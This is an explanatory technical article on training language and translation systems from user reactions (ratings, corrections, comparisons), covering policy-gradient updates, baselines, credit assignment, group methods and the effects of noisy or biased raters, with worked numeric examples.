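# Learning from user feedback in deployed language systems

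## What a user's reaction tells a system and what it leaves out

Learning from user feedback means training a language system on the reactions of the people who use it. The system may be a machine translator, a chatbot or a coding assistant, and the reaction may be a star rating, a thumbs-down, an accepted suggestion or an annoyed reply. Machine translation researchers studied this through the 2010s, often with simulated users, and chatbot companies have since tried it with real users. The data are attractive because ordinary use produces them. But a reaction applies only to the output the user saw, seldom includes a better one, and may be mistaken.

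To see what is missing, it helps to know how these systems produce text. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only a fragment of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the input and the words so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

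Here x is the input and y₁ to yₘ are the words of the output. Ordinary supervised training needs a reference output, which is a correct or ideal output that a person has written or checked. Training makes each word of the reference more probable given the words before it. The probabilities at each step add up to one, so raising the probability of the reference word lowers the total probability of all other words by the same amount. A single reference therefore indicates which word should gain probability at each step and, by implication, which words should lose it.

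### Six reactions to one sentence

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) reproduces a form Facebook used to ask users to rate machine translations from one to five stars. In the example, the German post "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" is translated as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital". That translation is fine, but suppose the system had produced "Heavy thunderstorm about the capital", since "über" can mean "over" or "about". The table below lists six signals a developer might then receive, ordered from most to least informative about a better output.

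| Signal | Example | What the developer learns about a better output |
|---|---|---|
| Reference output | A translator writes "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" | One complete good translation |
| Correction | The user changes "about" to "over" | An improved version, and the place of the fault |
| Written complaint | "It should be 'over'", or "wrong preposition", or just "wrong" | Anything from the remedy to the bare existence of a fault |
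| Choice between two versions | The user prefers "Bad storm over the capital" | Which of two versions is better, though both may be poor |
| Score | Two stars out of five | Roughly how good this version is |
| Click | The user copies the translation | Perhaps that this version was good enough |

The order is rough, and the rows overlap. Developers can train on a correction in the same way as on a reference, but a correction keeps much of the output it started from. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten paid participants, most of them translation students, corrected or marked errors in English-to-German translations of TED talks. In one sentence, the system had turned the program name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the wrong name was still there after the correction. The participants also rewrote sentences that were already adequate. They left only 0.29% of sentences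 unchanged when asked to correct them, but left 26.2% unmarked when asked only to mark the wrong words. Developers therefore can't assume that every edited word was wrong or that every unedited word was right.

Written complaints vary the most in how much they tell a system. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much this matters. It used one model to plant errors in good answers to hard programming, mathematics and logic questions, then asked a larger and a smaller model to revise them. Without feedback, the larger model repaired 86.3% of the answers and the smaller 49.2%. The rates rose to 89.7% and 59.5% when a message said only that something was wrong, to 92.8% and about 66% when it described the problem, and to 95.6% and 80.8% when it gave the fix. More specific feedback helped more, as one would expect,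 and the smaller model gained far more at every level. However, the feedback was always accurate because it came from the model that had planted the errors, and the revising models used it on the spot, without any training. The figures therefore indicate how much usable information each kind of message holds, but not how much of it a model could learn through training.

Real complaints often fall between these levels. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects, "I said YES or NO only." The objection doesn't include a corrected answer, but any reader can infer one.

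A user's choice between two versions shows a system which direction to improve in, but little else. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) treats a user's edit as a special case of such a choice, since the edited version is presumably better than the original, and notes that a bare choice omits both the strength of the preference and the reasons for it. A score for a single version doesn't include an alternative to compare it with. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) compared learning from scores with learning from choices in a simulation, where a program computed the feedback from hidden reference translations. A translation system built for parliamentary debates scored 25.8 on news commentary in BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a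 reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Learning from scores for single translations raised that to 27.1, and learning from comparisons raised it to 27.3. A system trained on news references reached 28.5, so scores alone closed a little under half of the gap between it and the original system. However, the learner only reordered a list of candidate translations, which is much easier than producing them.

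Comparisons are more informative than scores but may not always be the better choice. Sokolov and colleagues note that comparisons need two outputs and cost about twice as much as scores. In some settings, such as live speech translation, users have no time to make them. People may also give them less consistently. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that, after some filtering, raters of translations agreed more on five-point scores (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on choices between two versions (0.39).

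In the TED study, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, yet training on either raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6. The score was also 24.6 when Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each sentence's corrections to a single quality score. They suspect that automatic scoring against references hid some of the benefit of corrections, so this is weak evidence that the extra detail is worthless. The results more strongly suggest that a developer with a fixed number of hours should not automatically collect the most detailed feedback.

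### One output among 10^94

A developer can use a careful correction as a reference output. The rows below correction in the table are forms of weak supervision, which means training on signals that are easier to obtain than reference outputs but less informative or less accurate. The last two rows, the score and the click, are also bandit feedback, which is a judgement of only the output shown.

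The bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit," a term for a slot machine. In the textbook version, a gambler faces a row of slot machines and pulls one lever per round, seeing only what that machine pays and never what the others would have paid. Online advertising has the same structure. A site can record whether a visitor clicked the advertisement it showed, but not whether they would have clicked a different one. It must therefore sometimes show an advertisement whose performance is uncertain, in place of one known to do well, to find out how well it does.

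Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a language system writing a twenty-word sentence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^94 possible outputs (50,000^20). The user judges only one of them. If the user gives it two stars, the developer knows that the sentence is poor, but not which word is at fault or which other sentences would have received five.

The information in a user's reaction can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit per sampled output. A five-star rating can carry at most about 2.3 bits. By comparison, picking out one string among 10^94 equally likely strings would take about 312 bits.

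That comparison overstates the difference, for two reasons. First, much of what a reference contains is one translator's taste ("heavy" or "violent", "storm" or "thunderstorm"), and a model trained on it cannot separate the taste from the substance. Second, developers don't start with a model that treats all strings as equally likely. They normally start with one that has learned to translate tolerably from whatever references they had, and it assigns almost all of its probability to a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. User feedback is then needed only to choose among plausible candidates, which is feasible, unlike searching the whole space.

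### From a reaction to a reward

Before a developer can train on a user's reaction, someone has to turn it into a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning its probability distribution over outputs for each input. The system draws an output from the policy, the user reacts, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

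Turning a reaction into a number always involves some interpretation, and how much depends on the kind of reaction. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by the user, such as stars or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as a click, an accepted edit or a retyped request. Someone who copies "Heavy thunderstorm about the capital" may be satisfied with it, or could equally be sending it to a friend as a joke. Usage of the terms varies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot as implicit signals, although a user who holds a finger on a message and selects a heart is plainly judging it on purpose, which makes the heart explicit feedback.

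Feedback can also be sparse. Users give those hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Because the answer is nearly always no, knowing whether a given message got a heart provides about a hundredth of a bit of information on average.

To fill in the judgements that bandit feedback leaves out, Han and colleagues trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge an output. They assembled a million examples from live conversations, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained the model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. It could then score replies that no user had seen, but these scores are predictions, and any error in them passes into the reward.

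### Users and paid annotators

The usual alternative is to pay annotators for their judgements. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's chat model of that name, describes the standard arrangement, in which annotators write a prompt and choose between two responses, and the developers train a reward model on the choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the full process in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences can also come from users instead of hired staff. ChatGPT, for instance, occasionally shows its users two answers and asks them to pick one.

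The most obvious reason to learn from user feedback is that it costs less than paying annotators to compare responses. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, extrapolating from what one project paid crowdworkers in 2022. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70, and between ten seconds and five minutes of work. Long answers take longer to compare, and annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to produce a single preference between two responses to a difficult query. A user who leaves a star rating has already read the output for their own reasons, so the developer pays nothing for the reading. A popular service can also collect many reactions this way, because it gathers them for as long as people use it.

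The cost argument for user feedback has weakened, however, because a developer who wants only cheap labels can now get them from a language model. Banerjee and colleagues used two open models to generate and label conversations for about one cent each. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, models trained on this data did as well as or better than models trained on any of the human data they tried. A language model also judged these results, which may have favoured the synthetic data.

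A judge model cannot readily show what the user wanted. Annotators who invent their own prompts may not ask what the public asks, and they judge by the company's guidelines. Users bring real tasks, and Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, especially as those questions spread into subjects that annotators may not know. Someone who asks about a contract clause or a failing program has context that no outsider has, and will often find out whether the answer worked.

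A developer who relies on users rather than hired annotators gives up control over the feedback. An employer can check annotators' work by including questions with known answers, or by showing someone the same item twice to see whether the judgements match. Cai and Li observe that neither check is practical with users, who choose their own questions and have no obligation to give careful feedback, or any at all. Annotators also judge every item they are assigned, while users choose what to react to. On Meta's chatbot, heart reactions clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left a heart to say goodbye.

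## How a single score changes the gradient

Once a developer has turned a user's reaction into a reward, training has to use that one number to make a small change to every parameter of the model, and a large model has billions of them. Training on references and training on scores both calculate these changes with a gradient, but they take the gradient of different quantities. The gradient is a list of slopes that give the rate at which the quantity rises as each parameter rises. A training step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the quantity.

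When there is a reference output y*, the quantity is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it, so the update follows

∇ log P(y* | x)

where ∇ means "the gradient of". When there are only users' scores, there is no y* to put into this formula. The developer instead wants to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over everything the policy might produce, with each output weighted by its probability:

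J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y)

Here R(y) is the reward that a user would give to output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Nobody could collect that many ratings, but some algebra removes the need to. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities and leaves the users' opinions alone, so the gradient of J is the sum of R(y) × ∇P(y | x). The slope of a logarithm is ∇ log P = ∇P / P, so P × ∇ log P can stand in for ∇P:

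∇J = Σ P(y | x) × R(y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

The right-hand side is again an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, and sampling can estimate an average. The system draws one output from the policy, shows it to the user, receives R(y), and moves the parameters along

R(y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

This is the score-function gradient, where "score" is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability, not the user's score. Researchers also call it REINFORCE, after an algorithm Williams published in 1992. The estimate from a single draw may point in a poor direction, but its expected value is exactly ∇J.

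The supervised update and the score-function update have the same form. Supervised training gives a human-written output a weight of one, while training on scores weights a model-written output by the user's reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the formula does not require the slope of the reward. A developer can therefore use a human judgement as easily as an automatic metric.

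### Three outputs, one of them good

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only B is good, so users give it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The model computes these probabilities from three numbers called logits, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (the softmax function). The gradient of log P(B) with respect to B's logit is 1 − P(B), and with respect to each other logit it is minus that output's probability.

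With B as the reference, the update to the logits of A, B and C is therefore (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), and every training step applies it. With scores, the update depends on which output the model happens to draw:

| Output drawn | Chance | Reward | Update | Update with a baseline of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.06, 0.04, 0.02) |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) | (−0.56, 0.64, −0.08) |
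| C | 0.1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.14, 0.04, −0.18) |
| Average | | 0.2 | (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) | (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) |

The average update points in the same direction as the supervised one and is one-fifth as large. Four rounds in five produce no update, because a reward of zero makes the whole product zero. This wastes information, since a user who gives A a zero has indicated that A is bad.

### Subtracting a baseline

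The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a typical reward, so that the weight on the update becomes R(y) − b. The last column of the table uses the example's average reward, 0.2, as the baseline, and now every round changes the model. A draw of A, which earns less than the baseline, lowers A's logit and raises the other two.

The average is the same in both columns, and this holds for any baseline b that stays the same whichever output the model draws. The subtracted part averages out to b × Σ P(y | x) × ∇ log P(y | x), which equals b × Σ ∇P(y | x). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so their slopes add up to zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that the baseline may depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the sampled output given the prompt, and that breaking this rule biases the gradient.

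The baseline changes how widely the updates scatter around their average. The update to B's logit has a variance of 0.102 without a baseline and 0.058 with a baseline of 0.2. Averaging over n rounds divides the variance by n, so 56 ratings with the baseline give the same accuracy as 100 without it. The variance on C's logit, which is small, actually rises, but the total over the three logits falls from 0.182 to 0.110.

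A baseline matters more on a star scale because the lowest rating is one rather than zero. If bad outputs earned 1 and good ones 2, the average update would be the same as before, but its total variance without a baseline would be 1.10, about six times as large. Each update would raise the probability of whatever the model had just produced, good or bad, and the model would learn only because good outputs got a slightly larger increase. A baseline of 1.2 brings the variance back to 0.110.

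Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, describe the expected reward for a prompt as the baseline that minimises variance. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, say that it does so "under suitable conditions". It does not for the three outputs, where a baseline of 0.5 would cut the total variance further, to 0.069. The expected reward still achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction, and it is much easier to estimate. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards.

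### Simulated users in Heidelberg

Researchers at Heidelberg University ran two early tests of these updates on machine translation. In the earlier one, Sokolov and colleagues used a linear model that picked from lists of 5,000 candidate translations, and learning from scores alone raised BLEU from 25.8 to 27.1. Their update compares the features of the sampled translation with the average features of the list, then moves away from the sample in proportion to its error. They proved that this process settles at a point where the expected error is flat if the steps shrink on a suitable schedule. The proof doesn't establish that this point is the best one or how soon the learner reaches it. The learner made 100 passes over about 43,000 sentences, and its error fell unevenly.

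Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to a neural translator that generates its own sentences. They trained it on 1.6 million French–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then used scores alone to adapt it to news commentary and TED talks. They too used BLEU, which counts runs of words (usually one to four) shared with a reference translation and penalises translations that are too short. The best gains were 4.08 points on news, from 27.2 to 31.3, and 5.89 points on TED talks, from 24.4 to 30.2. Training the same starting model on the news reference translations raised it to 33.3, so scores alone produced two-thirds of that gain.

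Much of the gain came from the baseline. Without it, the same models improved by 2.89 points on news and 4.18 on TED talks. The baseline is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that varies with the one being estimated, so subtracting it cancels some of the noise. Kreutzer and colleagues also tried the score function itself as a control variate, with a separately estimated multiplier for every parameter. That made little difference, which suggests that the plain running average is both better and simpler.

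Training on scores also did less damage to the model's existing abilities than training on references. After adaptation to news, the score-trained model lost about two BLEU points on parliamentary text, while the reference-trained model lost nearly five. The reason may be that a model learning from scores trains only on sentences it was already likely to produce.

In both experiments, a program with access to hidden references simulated the user. Kreutzer and colleagues used gGLEU, a metric related to BLEU. It calculates the share of the translation's word runs that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's word runs that occur in the translation, then returns the smaller of the two. The learner had no access to the reference, but every reward and the final test depended on it.

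This simulated user was in most respects better than a real one. It gave finely graded, consistent scores and never skipped a sentence. The best run on news used about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences, or roughly 19 per sentence, and no reader would rate 19 translations of the same sentence. The simulated user was worse in one respect, because it would mark down "Violent storm over the capital" for not matching the reference, while a person might give it five stars. The experiments are good evidence that the update works when scores are accurate and plentiful, but they don't show whether people would supply such scores.

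### Good outputs that the model never tries

In the example with three outputs, the average update from scores was one-fifth the size of the supervised update because the model produced B one time in five. The same rule holds at any probability. If the model produced B one time in a thousand, the average update from scores would be one-thousandth the size of the supervised update, which would be near its largest. Training on scores therefore corrects a model most weakly where it is most wrong, which is where supervised training corrects it most strongly. If the model never samples an output, it gets no reward for that output, however good the output is.

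Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that all the methods they tested would fail without pre-training, because a model with random parameters would never produce a translation with a reward above zero. The pre-trained model need not be good, however. Nguyen and colleagues took translation models that had made only one pass over their supervised training data and improved them with simulated ratings. Average sentence-level BLEU on the rated translations rose by 7.07 points when translating from German and 3.60 from Chinese, but over 95% of the rated sentences had also been in the supervised data. On unseen text the gains were 1.61 and 0.92, smaller than the 3.94 and 2.31 from one pass over the references for the rated sentences.

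In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that even a well-trained translation model seldom explores enough. They simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 31,000, starting from a real model's probabilities. The right word earned a reward of 2, the ten words most likely at the start earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. After 100,000 updates, the right word had become the model's first choice only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million updates. In a German-to-English system, they found that when the first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

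"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" suggests that the improvements in earlier studies may have had little to do with rewards. Without a baseline, each update with a positive reward raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled, which is mostly words that were already likely. The model's distribution therefore becomes more sharply peaked, which may improve translations a little whatever the rewards are. In the paper's simulation, a constant reward for every word produced the same sharpening.

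Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this suspicion by adapting a German-to-English translator to TED talks. With a constant reward, BLEU stayed at its starting value of 19.7. With informative rewards and a baseline, it rose to 24.3. The distribution became sharper in both cases, so sharpening can't explain the gain. They also found that correct words could move up from low ranks when training used a baseline or sampled more widely. But when they trained on more text of the kind the model already knew, informative rewards and a baseline added only 0.7 points. Rewards evidently matter when the model has something to learn from them, and Choshen and colleagues had tested a case where it had little to learn.

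A developer can make a model explore more by raising its temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution before sampling, but this doesn't always help. In the TED adaptation without a baseline, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered the final BLEU score from 22.3 to 21.3, while reducing it to 0.8 raised the score to 23.3. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that less exploration helps when the text is unfamiliar to the model. Exploration also burdens live users, who have to read the experimental outputs.

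### One score for every word

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the score-function gradient for a whole output is

(R(y) − b) × Σ ∇ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The same number multiplies every term in the gradient. Suppose a user gives "Heavy thunderstorm about the capital" two stars out of five, a reward of 0.4, and the typical reward is 0.7. The update then applies a weight of −0.3 to every word, although only "about" is wrong. Training with a reference would have raised the probability of "over" at the third position, which would have identified the error.

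Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Enough ratings will solve it, because "thunderstorm" will also appear in translations that users like, while "about" in this position will keep appearing in ones they don't. Until then, the undeserved penalties add noise, and longer outputs have more words to assign credit to. The problem remains with newer models. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula above as the basis of current methods for language models and notes that it leaves word-level credit unresolved. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that only a small fraction of positions in a model's answer carry useful signal, although standard training spreads the update over all of them.

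A learned critic can help identify which words are responsible for a low score. The critic is a second model that reads an unfinished output and predicts the reward that the finished one will receive. Nguyen and colleagues used one to train a translation model with an actor-critic algorithm, where the actor is the policy, in this case the translator. For each sentence, the translator samples one translation and receives one rating. The critic predicts that rating before each word. The update for each word uses the actual rating minus the prediction made just before that word, and training then moves all of the critic's predictions closer to the actual rating.

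Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 after "Heavy thunderstorm" and 0.4 once "about" has appeared, and the rating turns out to be 0.4. The weight on "about" is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The weight on "the" is zero because the prediction had already fallen to 0.4, and the weight on "capital" is also zero if the prediction stays there. "Heavy" and "thunderstorm" still get negative weights they don't deserve, because the predictions before them were high too. Those errors average out only over other translations that begin the same way and end better. Even an accurate critic therefore solves only part of the problem, and it has to learn from the same sparse ratings as the policy.

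Nguyen and colleagues first tried a critic that estimated the value of every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. An earlier team had made such a critic work, but theirs had access to references and received a reward after every word. With only a single rating at the end, the critic tended to overrate words that the model rarely chose. Predicting one number for each unfinished sentence was easier. With this simpler critic, one pass over the ratings raised the average sentence-level BLEU of fully trained translators by 2.82 points from German and 1.08 from Chinese. On unseen text, the gains were 1.82 and 0.86, compared with 1.48 and 1.18 for one pass over the references. These ratings, too, came from a program with access to references.

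PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for training chatbots, still relies on a critic, although Xu and Ding call such critics unstable and computationally demanding to train, since a critic is typically as large as the policy. A critic is also of little use until it has learned something. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a method with an untrained critic fell well behind one without a critic early in training. An alternative is to measure the value of an unfinished answer directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which stops partway through an answer, has the model finish it several times and averages the rewards. A computer can check several endings to a mathematical proof, but users are unlikely to want to grade several endings to every unfinished reply. Other methods, which *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for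 Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) reviews, estimate word-level rewards from judgements of whole responses. These methods need no extra ratings, but their word-level rewards are inferred, not observed.

### Comparing two outputs

Pairwise feedback instead reduces noise by having the user compare two answers to the same request. If the request is hard, both answers are likely to be poor, and a harsh user would score both low. Only the difference between the answers affects the user's choice, so each answer in effect serves as the baseline for the other.

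Suppose the system instead draws two outputs independently from the three in the earlier example, and the user picks B if exactly one of them is B and otherwise expresses no preference. The user makes a choice in 32% of rounds, whereas a single score is above zero in 20%. If the update raises the chosen output's logit and lowers the other's, with half weight on each, the average update is again (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02). The variance on B's logit is 0.054, close to the 0.058 for a single score with a baseline. The developer no longer has to estimate a baseline, but the user has to read twice as much.

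Sokolov and colleagues used a cruder procedure called the dueling bandit. At each step, it nudges the model's parameters in a random direction and compares the nudged model's translation with the current model's. If the nudged model's translation is better, the procedure moves the parameters in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. The final BLEU score was only slightly higher than with single scores, but learning was faster and smoother.

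Kreutzer and colleagues created pairs for their neural translator by sampling one translation normally and altering how they sampled the other. At one random position in the second translation, they drew the word from a reversed distribution, in which the least likely words become the most likely. Drawing every word this way produced gibberish. They argued that the two translations can act as antithetic variates, which are estimates whose errors tend to go in opposite directions and so partly cancel when averaged, making each update less noisy. Training finished 10 to 100 times sooner than with single scores, but it stopped at a worse result, with gains of at most 1.79 points on news and 0.26 on TED talks, the latter not statistically significant. The altered translations may be partly responsible, since comparing a good translation with a deliberately damaged one gives little guidance on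 how to improve the good one.

### Several answers to one prompt

Most current methods for training language models on rewards avoid the single-sample problem by drawing several outputs for each prompt. The best-known, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each output in the group, subtracts the group's average score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A closely related method, leave-one-out, compares each output's score with the average score of the others.

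With the three outputs from earlier, a group of eight would contain at least one B 83% of the time. The group's average reward also serves as a baseline for that prompt, so an answer to a hard question is compared only with other answers to the same question. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward still produce no update, as Xu and Ding point out, so they waste computation.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's adaptation to TED talks gives an idea of how much extra samples help:

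| Training signal | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.7 |
| One score per sentence | 22.3 |
| One score per sentence, with a baseline | 24.3 |
| Five scores per sentence | 27.0 |
| Reference translations | 28.3 |

Scores close 31% of the gap without a baseline, 54% with one, and 85% with five samples. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the five-sample method also rescales probabilities within each set of samples and uses five times as much feedback. But it still uses no references, and its result is close to the one obtained with them.

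Kiegeland and Kreutzer remark that needing several samples makes this method less attractive for learning from people. A mathematics checker or a set of software tests can grade eight answers in moments, but a user who wants one answer would have to read eight and score each with equal care. The developer cannot easily spread the work over several users, because they seldom send the same request, and those who do may want different things. ChatGPT occasionally asks users to choose between two answers, which is about as much as a product can ask without annoying people. Developers who want groups therefore usually have a reward model do the scoring, as in the process Lambert describes, so the user's reaction affects the policy only indirectly.

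Several recent methods return to one sample per prompt, mainly because a group of samples has to wait for its longest answer. Xu and Ding replace the group with a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt. Their method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five sets of hard mathematics problems. Gong and colleagues estimate the baseline for a prompt from the rewards of other prompts in the same batch, giving more weight to the more informative ones. Their estimates from one sample per prompt were more accurate than GRPO's from eight.

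These methods carry over to user feedback less well than they first appear to, even though they suit settings with only one sample per prompt. Xu and Ding's estimate improves only when the same prompt recurs, which is routine with a fixed set of problems but rare in conversation. Gong and colleagues first use an automated checker to grade a set of answers to every prompt, so their method still needs repeated scoring, but at an earlier stage. The plain average over a batch of different prompts does carry over, because it needs only the users' own scores. It is a crude baseline, though, because an ordinary answer to an easy request looks like a success and an excellent answer to a hard one may look like a failure. In Gong and colleagues' tests, their own method had 69% less error than this average.

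A critic can predict the reward for a prompt that no one has sent before, so it may be the better option for live use. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a critic with single samples and reports that this method adapts to a changing environment in simulated online learning. Like the Heidelberg experiments, the simulation did not test the method with users.

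A product with enough traffic can also average the noise away. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a model to suggest a programmer's next edit and trains it on whether users accept or reject the suggestions. The company says the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Even without a baseline, averaging 10,000 rounds of the three-output example would reduce the typical error in B's update to 2% of the update. More traffic doesn't help with suggestions the model never makes, because they never receive a score.

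## Which errors slow learning and which change its goal

Averaging many ratings removes their errors only if the errors cancel. If they don't, extra ratings push the model further in the wrong direction. Let R(y) be the reward an output y deserves and R̃(y) the average reward users give it. The average score-function update uses R̃(y) in place of R(y), so an error's effect depends on how it changes R̃(y).

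### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose each rating is R(y) + ε, where ε is a random error that averages zero for every output. For example, a translation that deserves three stars might get four from one user and two from another. The average rating R̃(y) still equals R(y), so the errors raise the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. For each parameter, the added variance is the error variance σ² times the average square of that parameter's component of ∇ log P(y | x).

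In the earlier example with three outputs, the update to B's logit had a variance of 0.058 with a baseline. Rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 to that variance, so the developer would need about 1.7 times as many ratings for the same accuracy.

To slow learning without changing its goal, rating errors must average zero for each output separately. If users overrate fluent translations by half a star and underrate clumsy ones by half a star, the errors may cancel over the whole collection, but they still push training towards fluency.

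### Judgements flipped at random

A thumbs-up cannot be slightly wrong, only the opposite of what it should be. Suppose that accidents reverse a share e of all yes-or-no judgements. An output that deserves approval from a share p of users then gets it from

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first term, e, is the same for every output, so subtracting a baseline removes it. The difference in approval rate between any two outputs is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At e = 0.3, two translations that deserve approval rates of 60% and 40% get 54% and 46%, so a difference of 20 points becomes 8. Individual ratings vary hardly any less than before, and the noise in their average falls only with the square root of their number, so making up for a difference 2.5 times smaller takes about 2.5² times as many ratings, or roughly six times. At e = 0.4 it takes about 25 times as many, and at e = 0.5 the ratings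 contain no information.

People may also make one mistake more often than the other. A user who can't read the source language may approve half of the bad translations and rarely reject a good one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, give the general formula. Differences shrink by the factor

J = 1 − (share of bad outputs approved) − (share of good outputs rejected)

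Statisticians call J Youden's index. It equals 1 − 2e when both mistakes occur at rate e. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO under these errors and found that bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts.

They estimate that a positive J multiplies training time by roughly 1/J, which is 2.5 at e = 0.3. This is less than the sixfold increase above because their calculation treats each update as an exact average, and so omits the extra ratings needed to make a noisy average accurate.

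### Errors that favour the wrong output

Errors can also depend on the output. Then R̃(y) = R(y) + d(y), where d(y) is the average error for output y. If d(y) is the same for every output a user might see, as when a user rates everything one star too low, it does no harm, because a baseline for that user or request can remove it. It becomes harmful when it differs enough between outputs to reverse their ranking.

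If users approve a wrong output more often than a correct one, collecting more ratings makes the wrong output more likely to come out ahead. Suppose users approve a fluent but wrong translation 70% of the time and a clumsy but correct one 60% of the time. With 10 ratings of each, the wrong translation gets more approvals in about 60% of cases. That rises to about 92% with 100 ratings of each and over 99.99% with 1,000.

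Average error rates can hide this problem. Suppose 90% of a model's wrong translations are clumsy, and users approve 20% of these. The other 10% are fluent, and users approve 70% of them. Users then approve 25% of wrong translations overall. If they also reject 40% of correct ones, J is 0.35, which suggests that training will be slow but successful. Training does work at first, because clumsy translations quickly lose probability. But as fluent mistakes make up more of the remaining errors, the share of wrong translations that users approve rises towards 70%. J then falls towards −0.1, and the model's outputs start to shift from correct translations to fluent mistakes.

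### Simulating imperfect raters

In their 2017 translation experiments, Nguyen and colleagues distorted the simulated ratings in three ways to imitate human raters. The undistorted rating was a sentence-level BLEU score s between 0 and 1. They measured how much each distortion reduced the improvement from one pass of training.

| Imperfection | How they simulated it | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|---|
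| Coarse scale | Rounded s to one of g + 1 evenly spaced values | None with six or more values. With two, translators still gained at least one point |
| Inconsistency | Added random noise with an average of zero | None at about 20% of human variance. A loss of about 30% at full human variance |
| Harshness or leniency | Replaced s with s^ρ, where ρ above 1 is harsh and below 1 is lenient | A loss of no more than 10% for most values of ρ. Up to 35% at ρ = 4 |

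The noise came from real data, in which crowdworkers had rated each of 7,200 translated sentences several times. Ratings varied little for very good and very bad translations and most for middling ones. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. Users' ratings may vary more, because users don't have the reference translation that the crowdworkers had.

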